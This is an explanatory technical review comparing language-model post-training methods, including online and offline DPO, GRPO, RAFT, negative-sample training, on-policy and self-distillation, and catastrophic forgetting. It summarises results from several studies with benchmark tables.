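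They also found that their preference model, which took two responses together as input, slightly favoured one position even though they had randomised the order during its training. Online training could easily exploit this bias, so they ran the model on both orders and used the difference between its two outputs.

Reward models often favour long answers. In Lanchantin and colleagues' runs on user requests, this bias generally made responses longer during online and semi-online training. The researchers partly compensated by dividing the reward by length when they chose which checkpoint to keep, but this did not remove the incentive to write longer responses during training.

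Training against the reward model also harmed mathematical ability, which the reward model did not measure well. After online DPO on user requests alone, accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Over-optimisation is one possible cause, but the model may also have lost some mathematical skill because the training included few mathematics problems.

In mathematics, using an answer checker avoids many of these errors, but repeated rounds can still narrow the range of responses. The policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell substantially in the online and semi-online runs. Adding a reward for higher entropy did not reliably prevent this. Less varied responses could make later rounds less useful, since a prompt yields no preference pair when its answers are all correct or all wrong.

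Guo and colleagues showed that the labeller can strongly shape the policy. When they instructed the large language model doing the labelling to prefer shorter responses, the policy's average response length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, and its responses were still better than the SFT model's. A developer can use this control deliberately, but an accidental preference in the labeller can have a similar effect.

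An independent judge can detect some of this damage. Guo and colleagues used human raters and a different language model, Gemini Pro, to evaluate their policies. Xu and colleagues used the same reward model for labelling and evaluation, so a policy that learned to exploit that model would get a higher win rate. Their results show how refreshes affect the reward model's score, but they are weaker evidence of what people would prefer.

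### Generation, labelling and memory costs

Fully online DPO needs many labels. At 128 prompts per step, 12,000 steps require about 1.5 million pairs, or 3 million generated responses. Guo and colleagues also had their labeller score each pair in both orders, and they considered human labelling too expensive at this scale.

Refreshing responses less often need not reduce the number of labels, but it does reduce how often training must stop and wait for them. Xu and colleagues used 10,000 pairs in each of their summarisation runs (625 updates of 16 pairs each), whether they collected the pairs in one round or 625. Two rounds are feasible with human labellers, while new labels at every update in practice require an automatic labeller.

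Less frequent refreshes also make generation easier to parallelise. In fully online DPO, each batch of responses depends on the latest update, so generation and training have to alternate. With $s=100$, the sampler can generate all the responses for the next 100 updates in parallel. Lanchantin and colleagues expect this to save more time with larger models, where generation takes more compute, although the saving depends on the implementation.

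The system used 32 Nvidia H200 GPUs for training and another 8 for generating responses. It had to hold the policy, a separate copy of the policy for generation, a reference model and, for user requests, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Offline DPO needs only the policy and the reference model once the pairs are ready.

DPO uses less memory than GRPO in the training step because it trains on two responses per prompt, while GRPO trains on the whole group. Increasing the group from four responses to eight raised GRPO's Math500 accuracy from 55.7% to 58.1%, but a group of twelve reached 57.6%. Online DPO reached 58.7% with one pair per prompt. It still had to generate several responses to find a correct and an incorrect one, so the memory saving applies only to training.

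Lanchantin and colleagues tried to use the responses that DPO discards. For each mathematics problem, they paired every correct response with every incorrect one and averaged the DPO losses. This made no substantial difference. Adding the GRPO loss did not help either.

### Recipes for complete models

Developers' published recipes have shifted from using one preference method to combining several. Lanchantin and colleagues write that DPO was widely adopted after 2023 because it was simple and worked well, and they give Zephyr and Mistral AI's Mixtral as examples. They also note that in later studies, iterative versions of DPO performed much better than the standard offline version.

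The Tülu 3 recipe, which the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, combines training on stored preference pairs with online reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, was trained on such tasks with large-scale GRPO, and also on tasks without checkable answers.

In 2026, Zhao and colleagues described multi-stage training as a general pattern, with recent systems increasingly combining supervised data, preference training, online reinforcement learning and later transfer from teacher models. In their account, responses from outside the model can teach behaviour it would rarely produce, while its own responses expose its current mistakes. This is a reason to train on stored data before fresh data, as in the sequence that worked best for Zephyr in experiments by Sun and colleagues.

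The order of training stages can matter as much as the choice of loss. Lanchantin and colleagues used online DPO throughout and varied the order in which the model trained on mathematics and user requests. GPT-4o judged the responses for both instruction-following benchmarks in this table.

| Training | Math500 (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
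| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| User requests only | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| User requests, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then user requests | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training on user requests last erased the gain in mathematics, while training on mathematics last kept most of it and also gave the best Arena-Hard score. The two-stage runs had far more prompts than the run on user requests alone, so their higher instruction-following scores may partly reflect longer training. Longer training less easily explains the large difference in mathematics between the two orders, which a recipe that reported only the final model would not show.

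A list of training stages does not show how much each stage contributed. Researchers can investigate this for Tülu 3 because the model is available after SFT and before preference training. Geng and colleagues did so by replacing its preference pairs. Outside researchers cannot run this kind of test on a closed model without the checkpoints between its stages and the data used in each.

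## Reasoning, code and agent tasks with automatic checks

For some tasks, a program can label the responses. It compares a final math answer with the known one, or runs generated code against test cases, and returns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Researchers call training on these rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The policy usually generates its own training responses, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of the incorrect ones.

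### How GRPO contrasts responses

GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, samples a group of $G$ responses to each prompt from a recent copy of the policy. Response $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantage then multiplies the update for every token of that response, with clipping as in PPO. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433, so the correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The four advantages sum to zero. A group of one correct and one wrong response is a preference pair, with advantages of +1 and −1. If all the responses are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect.

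Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, show that this contrast is present in any mixed group. Suppose $m$ responses are correct and $n$ are wrong, and write $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ for the average gradients of their log-probabilities. Leaving out clipping and the division by response length, GRPO's update direction is

$$\frac1G\sum_i A_i\,g_i=\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{G}\,\big(\bar g_+-\bar g_-\big)$$

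The difference in brackets is the average of $g_i-g_j$ over every pair of a correct response $i$ and a wrong response $j$. A DPO update on one pair has the same form. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also derives a weighted contrastive loss from GRPO, whose contrasting samples come from the previous policy.

The factor in front sets each prompt's weight. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* identifies it as the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is largest when half the responses are correct. In a group of 16, a prompt with one correct response has about 48% of the weight of an evenly split one. The variant Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which lowers this figure to 23%. DAPO, another variant, discards groups whose responses all have the same reward.

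Wu and colleagues also use the contrast between correct and wrong responses to explain why GRPO's updates are less noisy than those of basic policy-gradient methods. The same model writes both responses to the same prompt, so their gradients are likely to be correlated, and subtracting one from the other cancels some of the noise. If the correlation is $\rho$, subtracting the best multiple of the wrong response's gradient reduces the variance to $1-\rho^2$ times that of the correct response's gradient alone. But GRPO fixes the multiple at 1 when it subtracts the wrong response's average gradient. If the two gradients have equal variance, this gives $2(1-\rho)$ times the variance of the correct response's gradient alone, so it reduces noise only when $\rho$ is above 0.5.

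### Where the equivalence with DPO stops

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) states as a theorem that, when rewards are 0 or 1 and updates are not clipped, the GRPO and DPO gradients are both sums of the same pairwise differences, with different positive weights. This is a weak form of equivalence, because by the same standard DPO would be equivalent to any variant that replaces its loss curve with another steadily decreasing one.

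How each method weights its updates determines when training stops. DPO gives a pair less weight as the policy separates its two responses relative to the reference model. GRPO's weight depends only on how many responses in the group are correct, so updates continue until the responses are all correct or all incorrect. GRPO can include a KL penalty, but Wu and colleagues leave it out of their analysis, whereas DPO's reference model is part of its loss. The two methods can therefore make similar individual updates and still produce different policies. GRPO also samples new responses during training, while standard DPO uses stored ones.

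Wu and colleagues derived their result for rewards of 0 or 1 and left continuous rewards to future work. The pairwise form itself extends easily. For any rewards with mean $\bar r$,

$$\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)\,g_i=\frac1G\sum_{i<j}(r_i-r_j)(g_i-g_j)$$

so each pair counts in proportion to the difference between its rewards.

### Two responses instead of sixteen

If GRPO works by contrasting responses, two responses per prompt might be enough. Wu and colleagues tested this by training three models on mathematics problems with groups of 2 and 16 responses. The table shows results after training on the MATH dataset. AIME is a competition with 30 problems, and the last column gives the percentage of problems that at least one of 32 responses solved.

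| Model | Group size | Training time (hours) | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | AIME 2025, any of 32 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | untrained | – | 31.8 | 3.6 | 22.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 2 | 2.1 | 69.3 | 9.5 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16 | 8.5 | 70.2 | 10.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen 7B | untrained | – | 47.2 | 5.0 | 25.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 2 | 2.4 | 75.2 | 12.8 | 38.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 16 | 9.3 | 75.9 | 13.2 | 34.2 |
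| DeepSeek 1.5B | untrained | – | 65.1 | 22.4 | 42.8 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 2 | 7.1 | 74.4 | 24.9 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 16 | 38.4 | 76.0 | 27.0 | 56.4 |

Across all the mathematics runs, training with groups of two responses reached 98.1% of the average score achieved with groups of 16, using one eighth of the responses and 21% of the training time. The 98.1% figure includes what the models could already do before training. With groups of two, the DeepSeek model improved 85% as much as with groups of 16 on MATH-500 and 54% as much on AIME. The Qwen models' gains shrank much less.

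Small groups may do worse on hard problems. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance of getting both correct and wrong answers is 9.5% in two attempts and 56% in 16. Wu and colleagues prove that smaller groups are no less likely to find a correct answer if the total number of responses is the same and the policy doesn't get worse. But in their main runs, the smaller groups had only an eighth as many responses in total. Large groups also give relatively more weight to problems with very high or very low success rates. The weight of a problem with a 5% success rate, relative to one with a 50% success rate, is about 2.3 times as large in a very large group as in a group of two.

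In longer runs, Wu and colleagues replaced groups of two whose responses were both correct or both wrong. This version outperformed groups of 16 in less time. Groups of two were also effective for geometry problems with images and for code generation. The experiments show that GRPO does not need accurate estimates of a prompt's average reward. They do not measure what the wrong responses add, because every run contrasted correct responses with wrong ones.

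### Training on correct answers alone

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested training without the wrong responses. They used RAFT, which samples several responses to each problem and fine-tunes the policy on the correct ones. At each iteration, the policy generated four responses to each of 1,024 problems. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

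| Training | Uses wrong responses | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.6 | 14.0 |
| RAFT | no | 49.9 | 26.3 |
| RAFT++ | no | 52.5 | 27.5 |
| Iterative DPO | yes | 48.2 | – |
| REINFORCE | yes | 52.9 | 23.4 |
| PPO | yes | 51.8 | 27.0 |
| GRPO | yes | 53.9 | 29.4 |

RAFT++, an improved version of RAFT, achieved 95% of GRPO's gain on the Qwen model and 88% on Llama. On Llama, it beat REINFORCE, which trains on wrong responses as well as correct ones. Iterative DPO scored lower than even plain RAFT on the Qwen model. By contrast, Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO matched GRPO on mathematics, although the two studies used different models and code.

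RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. The entropy of the RAFT++ policy had fallen quickly, which suggests that it was exploring fewer ways to solve each problem. Xiong and colleagues then raised the upper clipping limit, so that tokens could become more probable before clipping stopped their updates. This kept entropy steadier and improved RAFT++ later in training. Raising the limit is therefore another way to maintain exploration, besides training on wrong responses.

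Both versions of RAFT can make several updates from one batch, so responses can become stale. RAFT++ adjusts for this by weighting each token by PPO's probability ratio, with clipping. Together, the weighting and clipping added 2.6 points with Qwen and 1.2 with Llama. Using the ratio without clipping did worse than plain RAFT, perhaps because a few extreme ratios caused very large updates. The gain may therefore come partly from limiting how far each batch can move the policy. In the semi-online DPO runs described earlier, by contrast, refreshing responses only every 100 updates did no clear harm on mathematics.

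### Prompts with no correct answer

REINFORCE did poorly with Llama, so Xiong and colleagues changed one part of it at a time. Their basic version gave each correct response a reward of +1 and each wrong one −1, without subtracting an average. Removing problems where all four responses were wrong improved the reward substantially, while removing only those where all four were correct helped little. Dividing by the standard deviation added little once both kinds of problem were removed.

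It makes sense mathematically that problems with no correct sampled answers do harm. If the policy never solves a problem, the updates lower the log-probability of all its samples equally. This has no effect on average, as in DPO with rejected responses from the current policy, so the updates add only noise.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO improves on REINFORCE mainly by ignoring groups in which every answer is wrong. This cannot be the whole explanation, at least with their settings. Subtracting the group's average reward also sets the advantages in an all-wrong group to zero, but in their experiment this change alone did not improve the reward, and it increased the KL divergence.

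A group of responses that are all wrong can still be useful if the training method distinguishes between them. *Don't Waste Mistakes* describes a version of GRPO that restores a contrast within the group by giving wrong responses different rewards according to the model's confidence in them. This version outperformed standard GRPO on MATH for both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, with larger gains on harder problems.

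### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained one policy only on its correct responses and another only on its wrong ones, by making those less likely. The policies learned from eight responses to each of the 7,500 problems in MATH's training set.

They measured pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ responses to a problem is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 also reflects how varied the policy's attempts are. To estimate it, they sampled $N$ responses, counted the $c$ correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random set of $k$ would include at least one:

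$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

averaged over problems. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The weighted version of REINFORCE in the last row uses both kinds of response but gives the correct ones only a tenth of the weight.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 (%) | MATH, pass@8 (%) | MATH, pass@256 (%) | AIME 2025, pass@1 (%) | AIME 2025, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
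| None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Weighted REINFORCE | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training only on wrong responses raised pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points, almost as much as GRPO did, without lowering pass@256. Training only on correct responses raised pass@1 by 10.9 points but lowered pass@256 by 5.7. The AIME differences at pass@256 are less certain because a single problem changes the score by 3.3 points.

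The effect was stronger with Qwen3-4B, which Zhu and colleagues trained and tested with its mode for reasoning at length before answering turned off. Training on wrong responses raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the original model's 94.5% with that mode on. Training on correct responses brought no improvement. Zhu and colleagues also report that training on wrong responses alone improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

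Zhu and colleagues explain the difference through the gradient at each token. Raising a sampled token's probability lowers that of every alternative, including other good ones. When a sampled token's probability is lowered, the alternatives gain in proportion to their current probabilities, so most of the gain goes to tokens that were already likely. Under their formula, near-certain tokens also change very little, which protects basic grammar and knowledge. If a token's probability is 99%, the gradient on its logit is about 4% as large as at 50%.

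This mechanism is closely related to the squeezing effect, which is weaker when training lowers the probability of responses that the policy itself generated. Here, a checker also keeps penalising the policy if it switches to another wrong answer.

### Why the two kinds of sample behave differently

The results are surprising because the two objectives are the same. Maximising the total probability of correct responses also minimises the total probability of wrong ones, because the two totals sum to 1. With exact gradients, both objectives would produce the same updates, so the differences must come from how training estimates and applies the gradients, through sampling, clipping, length normalisation, or repeated updates on one batch.

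An example shows how sampling could matter. A policy with a separate logit for each answer assigns a probability of 40% to each of two correct answers and 20% to a wrong one. The table shows the probabilities after one update with a step size of 1.

| Answer | Before | After raising the first correct answer | After lowering the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First correct | 40% | 62.8% | 46.5% |
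| Second correct | 40% | 23.1% | 46.5% |
| Wrong | 20% | 14.1% | 7.0% |

Raising the probability of the first correct answer lowers that of the second, while lowering the probability of the wrong answer raises both equally. The policy samples each correct answer 40% of the time, and the two methods change the logits identically when averaged over all samples. But real training uses only a few samples per problem, so one correct answer can become more likely than the other by chance early on, and the policy then samples it more often. This would explain the faster loss of entropy and the lower pass@256, though neither study tested it directly.

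The same reasoning helps explain why RAFT came so close to GRPO. With enough fresh samples from the policy, raising the probability of correct responses and lowering that of wrong ones change the policy in the same direction on average, so doing both mainly affects noise and diversity. In stored pairs, however, the rejected responses can contain information that the chosen ones lack.

The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Both trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and with that model, RAFT++ and the correct-only training of Zhu and colleagues each came within about two points of GRPO's accuracy or slightly above it, while the policy's entropy fell quickly. With Qwen3-4B, however, GRPO raised pass@1 on MATH to 93.9%, and training on correct responses did not help. The studies' apparent disagreement about wrong responses may reflect differences in the policies' ability. In the study by Zhu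 and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 63% of the MATH test problems before training, while Xiong and colleagues ran their REINFORCE experiments on a Llama model that solved 27% of Math500. The weaker model probably failed to produce any correct responses for many more problems.

Zhu and colleagues found that training only on wrong responses for hundreds of updates eventually reduced performance, but the weighted version did not. They tested mainly Qwen models, which already reason well, so the method may work less well with a weaker model. Wrong solutions also often share correct steps with right ones. *ResRL* argues that penalising wrong responses may suppress this shared content, and proposes separating it from what is specific to the wrong response. Shared content also causes likelihood displacement in DPO.

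### Research agents trained offline

A research agent may search the web and read pages a dozen times before it answers, which makes fresh responses slow and expensive to generate. *OffSeeker* reports that 50 GRPO updates with an 8B agent cost about \$350 in search fees, and that each update took 20 to 30 minutes.

OffSeeker trains Qwen3-8B in two offline stages. The first is SFT on 33,000 research sessions recorded from proprietary models. The resulting model then attempts each task several times, and a language model scores the attempts for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. Pairing each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst gives up to four pairs per task. The second stage is DPO on about 21,000 of these pairs.

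The second stage is offline because the pairs stay fixed, but the SFT model wrote the responses, so they are on-policy when DPO begins. Zhao and colleagues distinguish between training that makes useful behaviour reachable and training that improves behaviour the model can already reach. In OffSeeker, training on the proprietary models' sessions mostly does the first, and training on the model's own attempts does the second. The result is therefore not evidence that an agent can learn equally well from preference pairs that other models wrote.

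The table compares scores before and after the second stage for OffSeeker and two agents that used online reinforcement learning. GAIA tests general assistants, BrowseComp and its Chinese version contain questions whose answers are hard to find online, and HLE consists of expert-level questions. The OffSeeker paper took the other agents' scores from earlier reports.

| Agent | Second stage | GAIA (%) | BrowseComp-ZH (%) | BrowseComp (%) | HLE (%) |
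|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker 8B | offline DPO | 47.6 → 51.5 | 24.2 → 26.6 | 10.6 → 12.8 | 11.7 → 13.8 |
| DeepDive 9B | online | – | 15.7 → 15.1 | 5.6 → 6.3 | – |
| WebSailor-v2 30B | online | 66.0 → 74.1 | 28.3 → 44.1 | 24.4 → 35.3 | 23.9 → 30.6 |

The OffSeeker paper concludes that strong agents do not require online reinforcement learning. Its final scores support this for small agents. OffSeeker beat WebExplorer-8B, which used online training, on three of six benchmarks and lost on the other three. But OffSeeker already had most of its ability after SFT, and DPO added only 2.2 points on average. Online training added much more to WebSailor-v2's scores, 7 to 16 points, but little or nothing to DeepDive's on the two BrowseComp tests.

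These agents differ in size, data and starting ability, so the table cannot show whether online training would have improved OffSeeker more than DPO did. A direct test would start GRPO and DPO from the same SFT model and give both the same number of attempts and the same evaluator. Refreshing the pairs once or twice would also help, since that might capture much of the benefit of full online training with fewer resources.

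The paper lists OffSeeker's training cost in search fees as zero, but collecting the training data required searches. At the paper's estimates of 15 searches per task and \$1 per 1,000 searches, the 33,000 SFT sessions alone would cost about \$495. The advantage of offline data is that developers can pay for them once and reuse them.

### What carries over to human preferences

GRPO can also use scores from a reward model, and the pairwise form still holds. However, dividing by the standard deviation is riskier with these scores. If four good responses score 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. GRPO then pushes the first response down almost as strongly as it would push down a much worse one, even if the small difference in score is only reward model error. With an automatic check, four correct answers would all get the same reward and cause no update.

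Training only on negative samples does not transfer directly from automatic checks to reward models. Zhu and colleagues point out that after normalisation, a reward model's score can become positive or negative depending on the other responses in the batch. A response with a negative advantage scored low relative to the rest of its batch, but it may still be good. A developer would need some absolute standard, such as a minimum acceptable score, to decide which responses to penalise.

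In the experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, online training beat offline training on both checkable mathematics and open-ended requests, so the benefit of fresh responses does carry over to open-ended requests. It is less certain that the benefit of diversity does. A high pass@256 is useful if a program can pick out the correct answer from 256 attempts. For an ordinary user request, a reward model would have to choose, and best-of-$n$ selection is also prone to over-optimisation.

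## Training on the model's own outputs without preference pairs

On-policy distillation trains a language model, the student, on responses it has just written, without comparing chosen and rejected responses. A second model, the teacher, assigns a probability to every token in the response, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The same loss also works on stored texts, so comparing training on those texts with training on the student's own responses gives a fairly direct measure of what sampling adds. Studies of forgetting provide another measure by comparing how training on self-generated and external responses affects the model's earlier abilities.

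### How the student learns from a teacher

The older way to distil a model is to run SFT on texts that the teacher wrote. The student learns to continue the teacher's text, but when it is used it has to continue its own. If the student has a 1% chance at each token of writing something the teacher would not, about 87% of its 200-token responses will contain at least one such token, and its training data contain few examples of how to continue after one.

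Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, which the AI company published in 2025, uses this loop instead:

1. The student writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The trainer runs each response through the teacher once, to get the teacher's probability for each token.
3. Each token $y_t$ gets an advantage, $A_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $y_{<t}$ is the text so far.
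4. The student receives a policy-gradient update with these advantages, and the loop starts again.

The student's average advantage at a given point in the text is the negative of the reverse KL divergence between its next-token distribution and the teacher's. Raising this average brings the two distributions closer together in the contexts the student produces.

The table shows an example with one position and three possible tokens. The last column gives the average update, without the step size, assuming each token has a separate logit.

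| Token | Student | Teacher | Advantage | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 20% | −1.10 | −0.42 |
| Second | 30% | 70% | +0.85 | +0.38 |
| Third | 10% | 10% | 0 | +0.04 |

In on-policy distillation, when the student samples the first token, the update lowers that token's probability. The method therefore has a negative gradient, unlike SFT on the teacher's texts, even though it uses no preference pairs.

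The feedback is also more detailed than in GRPO, which assigns a single advantage to a whole response. In one example from Thinking Machines Lab, a small student model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The tokens that began the misleading steps received the largest penalties. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it was predictable from the text before it.

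### One loss on stored and student-written texts

*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) introduced the general form of the method. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the fraction of training texts that the student writes, and the rest come from a stored dataset. Experimenters choose the divergence between student and teacher separately, so they can change the source of the texts without changing the teacher or the loss.

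The teacher was a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters, and the students had 77 million, 250 million or 800 million. All of them had first gone through SFT, because a teacher's feedback is of little use on incoherent text. Agarwal and colleagues set the student-written share of the training text, $\lambda$, to 0, 0.5 and 1, and compared the results on news summaries, English–German translation and GSM8K maths problems. On summaries, $\lambda=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$ both consistently beat stored text alone. On translation and maths, using only the student's own text worked best.

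On-policy distillation with 5% of the summarisation articles and no reference summaries did better than distillation with the full dataset and its references. Averaged over student sizes, its gains were 2.1 times those of the standard distillation methods on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on maths.

No divergence was best on every task. Reverse KL was much better than forward KL for general instruction following, while forward KL did well on maths. On summaries, the more mode-seeking divergences gave better but less varied text at high sampling temperatures. The advantage of student-written text therefore does not depend on reverse KL. The models were small, though, and the maths teacher solved only 27.9% of the problems.

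### Scores and compute on competition maths

Thinking Machines Lab tested on-policy distillation on Qwen3-8B-Base. Supervised fine-tuning on 400,000 stored prompts and responses from a reasoning model first brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, on about 77,000 prompts, then raised the score to 70%.

The company extrapolated from its SFT runs and estimated that SFT would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. The extra training would take $1.5\times10^{21}$ floating-point operations, about nine times the $1.7\times10^{20}$ that on-policy distillation used for student and teacher together. The ratio rises to about 30 if the compute for generating the SFT data is included. Both ratios assume that the trend continues, since nobody ran the larger SFT experiment.

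Qwen3's developers made the comparison with reinforcement learning, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes their figures. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teacher's texts | 55.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

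The tenfold difference in compute between the last two rows is better seen as evidence for the value of feedback on every token. It doesn't measure the effect of sampling, because both rows use the student's own responses. The comparison with SFT changes both the source of the text and the direction of the KL divergence, so it doesn't isolate the effect of sampling either.

On-policy distillation also requires a teacher that already has the ability the student is meant to learn. Thinking Machines Lab counted compute as if the teacher were the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, but used Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better. Qwen3-8B is a finished model the same size as the student, and the compute figures don't include the compute used to train it.

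### A model as its own teacher

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, removed the need for a separate teacher model. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), starts from expert demonstrations, as SFT does. The same model acts as the teacher when its prompt includes a demonstration and as the student when it doesn't. The student writes a response, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. The demonstration influences these target probabilities, but the student isn't trained to reproduce its wording.

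Shenfeld and colleagues report that SDFT achieved higher accuracy than SFT, with much less forgetting, across tasks that taught new skills or new facts. One model also learned several skills in sequence without losing the earlier ones. *iSDFT* (2026) says that the teacher's parameters in SDFT are a moving average of the student's, and points out that SDFT treats the teacher's distribution as the full solution at every token, which favours learning the new task over staying close to the old model.

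*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) finds that, in theory, self-distillation and SFT differ little on a single task. If that holds in practice, the main benefit of training on self-generated text would be that the model retains more of what it already knew. SDFT's higher accuracy on new tasks suggests that self-generated text also helps the model learn them, although the theorems rest on assumptions that real training may not meet.

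Self-distillation can also make a model worse if the teacher is a poor target, even though the student trains on its own responses. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) tested five Qwen3 and OLMo models that reason at length before answering, and gave the teacher copy of each model privileged information such as the solution to a maths problem. Accuracy on three competition benchmarks, averaged over 16 attempts per problem, fell by up to 17% in relative terms. One possible reason is that a model given the solution assigns low probability to the exploring and checking that a model without it needs.

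### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Training on a new task often damages abilities the model already had, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. The SFT responses for maths came from DeepSeek-R1 and those for chemistry from GPT-4o. GRPO used a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. The researchers trained dozens of models with different hyperparameters and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between performance on the new task and on six unrelated benchmarks.

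As performance on the new task improved, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed with GRPO but fell with SFT, most sharply in the maths runs. Repeating the chemistry SFT runs with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters did not improve the trade-off.

To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers built a task small enough to run to convergence hundreds of times. A network saw a handwritten digit and had to name any digit of the same parity, so an image of a 4 had five correct labels. The network had also learned to classify clothing, and its later accuracy on clothing measured forgetting. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi_\theta$, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models,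 KL divergence accounted for 71%.

This divergence averages over the starting model's outputs, which is the opposite direction from the usual RLHF penalty. In the digit task, the divergence in the RLHF direction predicted forgetting nearly as well, at 93%.

Sampling from the policy tends to keep the KL divergence to the starting model small. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time, and wrong answers 60% of the time. Keeping only its correct samples gives a target distribution of 75% for the first answer and 25% for the second. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this target has the smallest KL divergence to the starting model of any distribution with perfect accuracy, here 0.92. An SFT dataset that always uses the second answer is equally accurate, but its divergence is 2.30.

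They also prove that policy-gradient training converges to the closest perfect policy, but the proof assumes conditions that neural networks generally do not meet. In the digit task, SFT on labels that minimised the distance caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reduced forgetting is therefore not unique to reinforcement learning, since training on a suitable stored dataset can also achieve it.

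### Separating the source of the responses from the loss

GRPO differs from SFT in both its sampling and its use of a negative gradient. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences by comparing four objectives on the chemistry task.

| Objective | Who writes the responses | Lowers wrong responses | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | current policy | yes | little |
| 1–0 REINFORCE | current policy | no | little |
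| SFT | other model | no | much more |
| SimPO | other models | yes | much more |

The objective called 1–0 REINFORCE trains only on the policy's correct answers, as RAFT does. It behaved like GRPO, while SimPO behaved like SFT. Both on-policy methods also reached the same accuracy as SFT and SimPO with a smaller KL divergence. Forgetting therefore depended on the source of the responses, and the negative gradient made little difference. However, the experiment covered only one task and one 3B model. SimPO also has no reference model to limit how far the policy moves, so DPO, which has one, might have forgotten less.

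In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test on four Llama and Qwen models. They trained each on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The SFT data were correct responses from a 70B Llama model. Each cell below gives the gain on the trained task, then the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

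| Model | Trained task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
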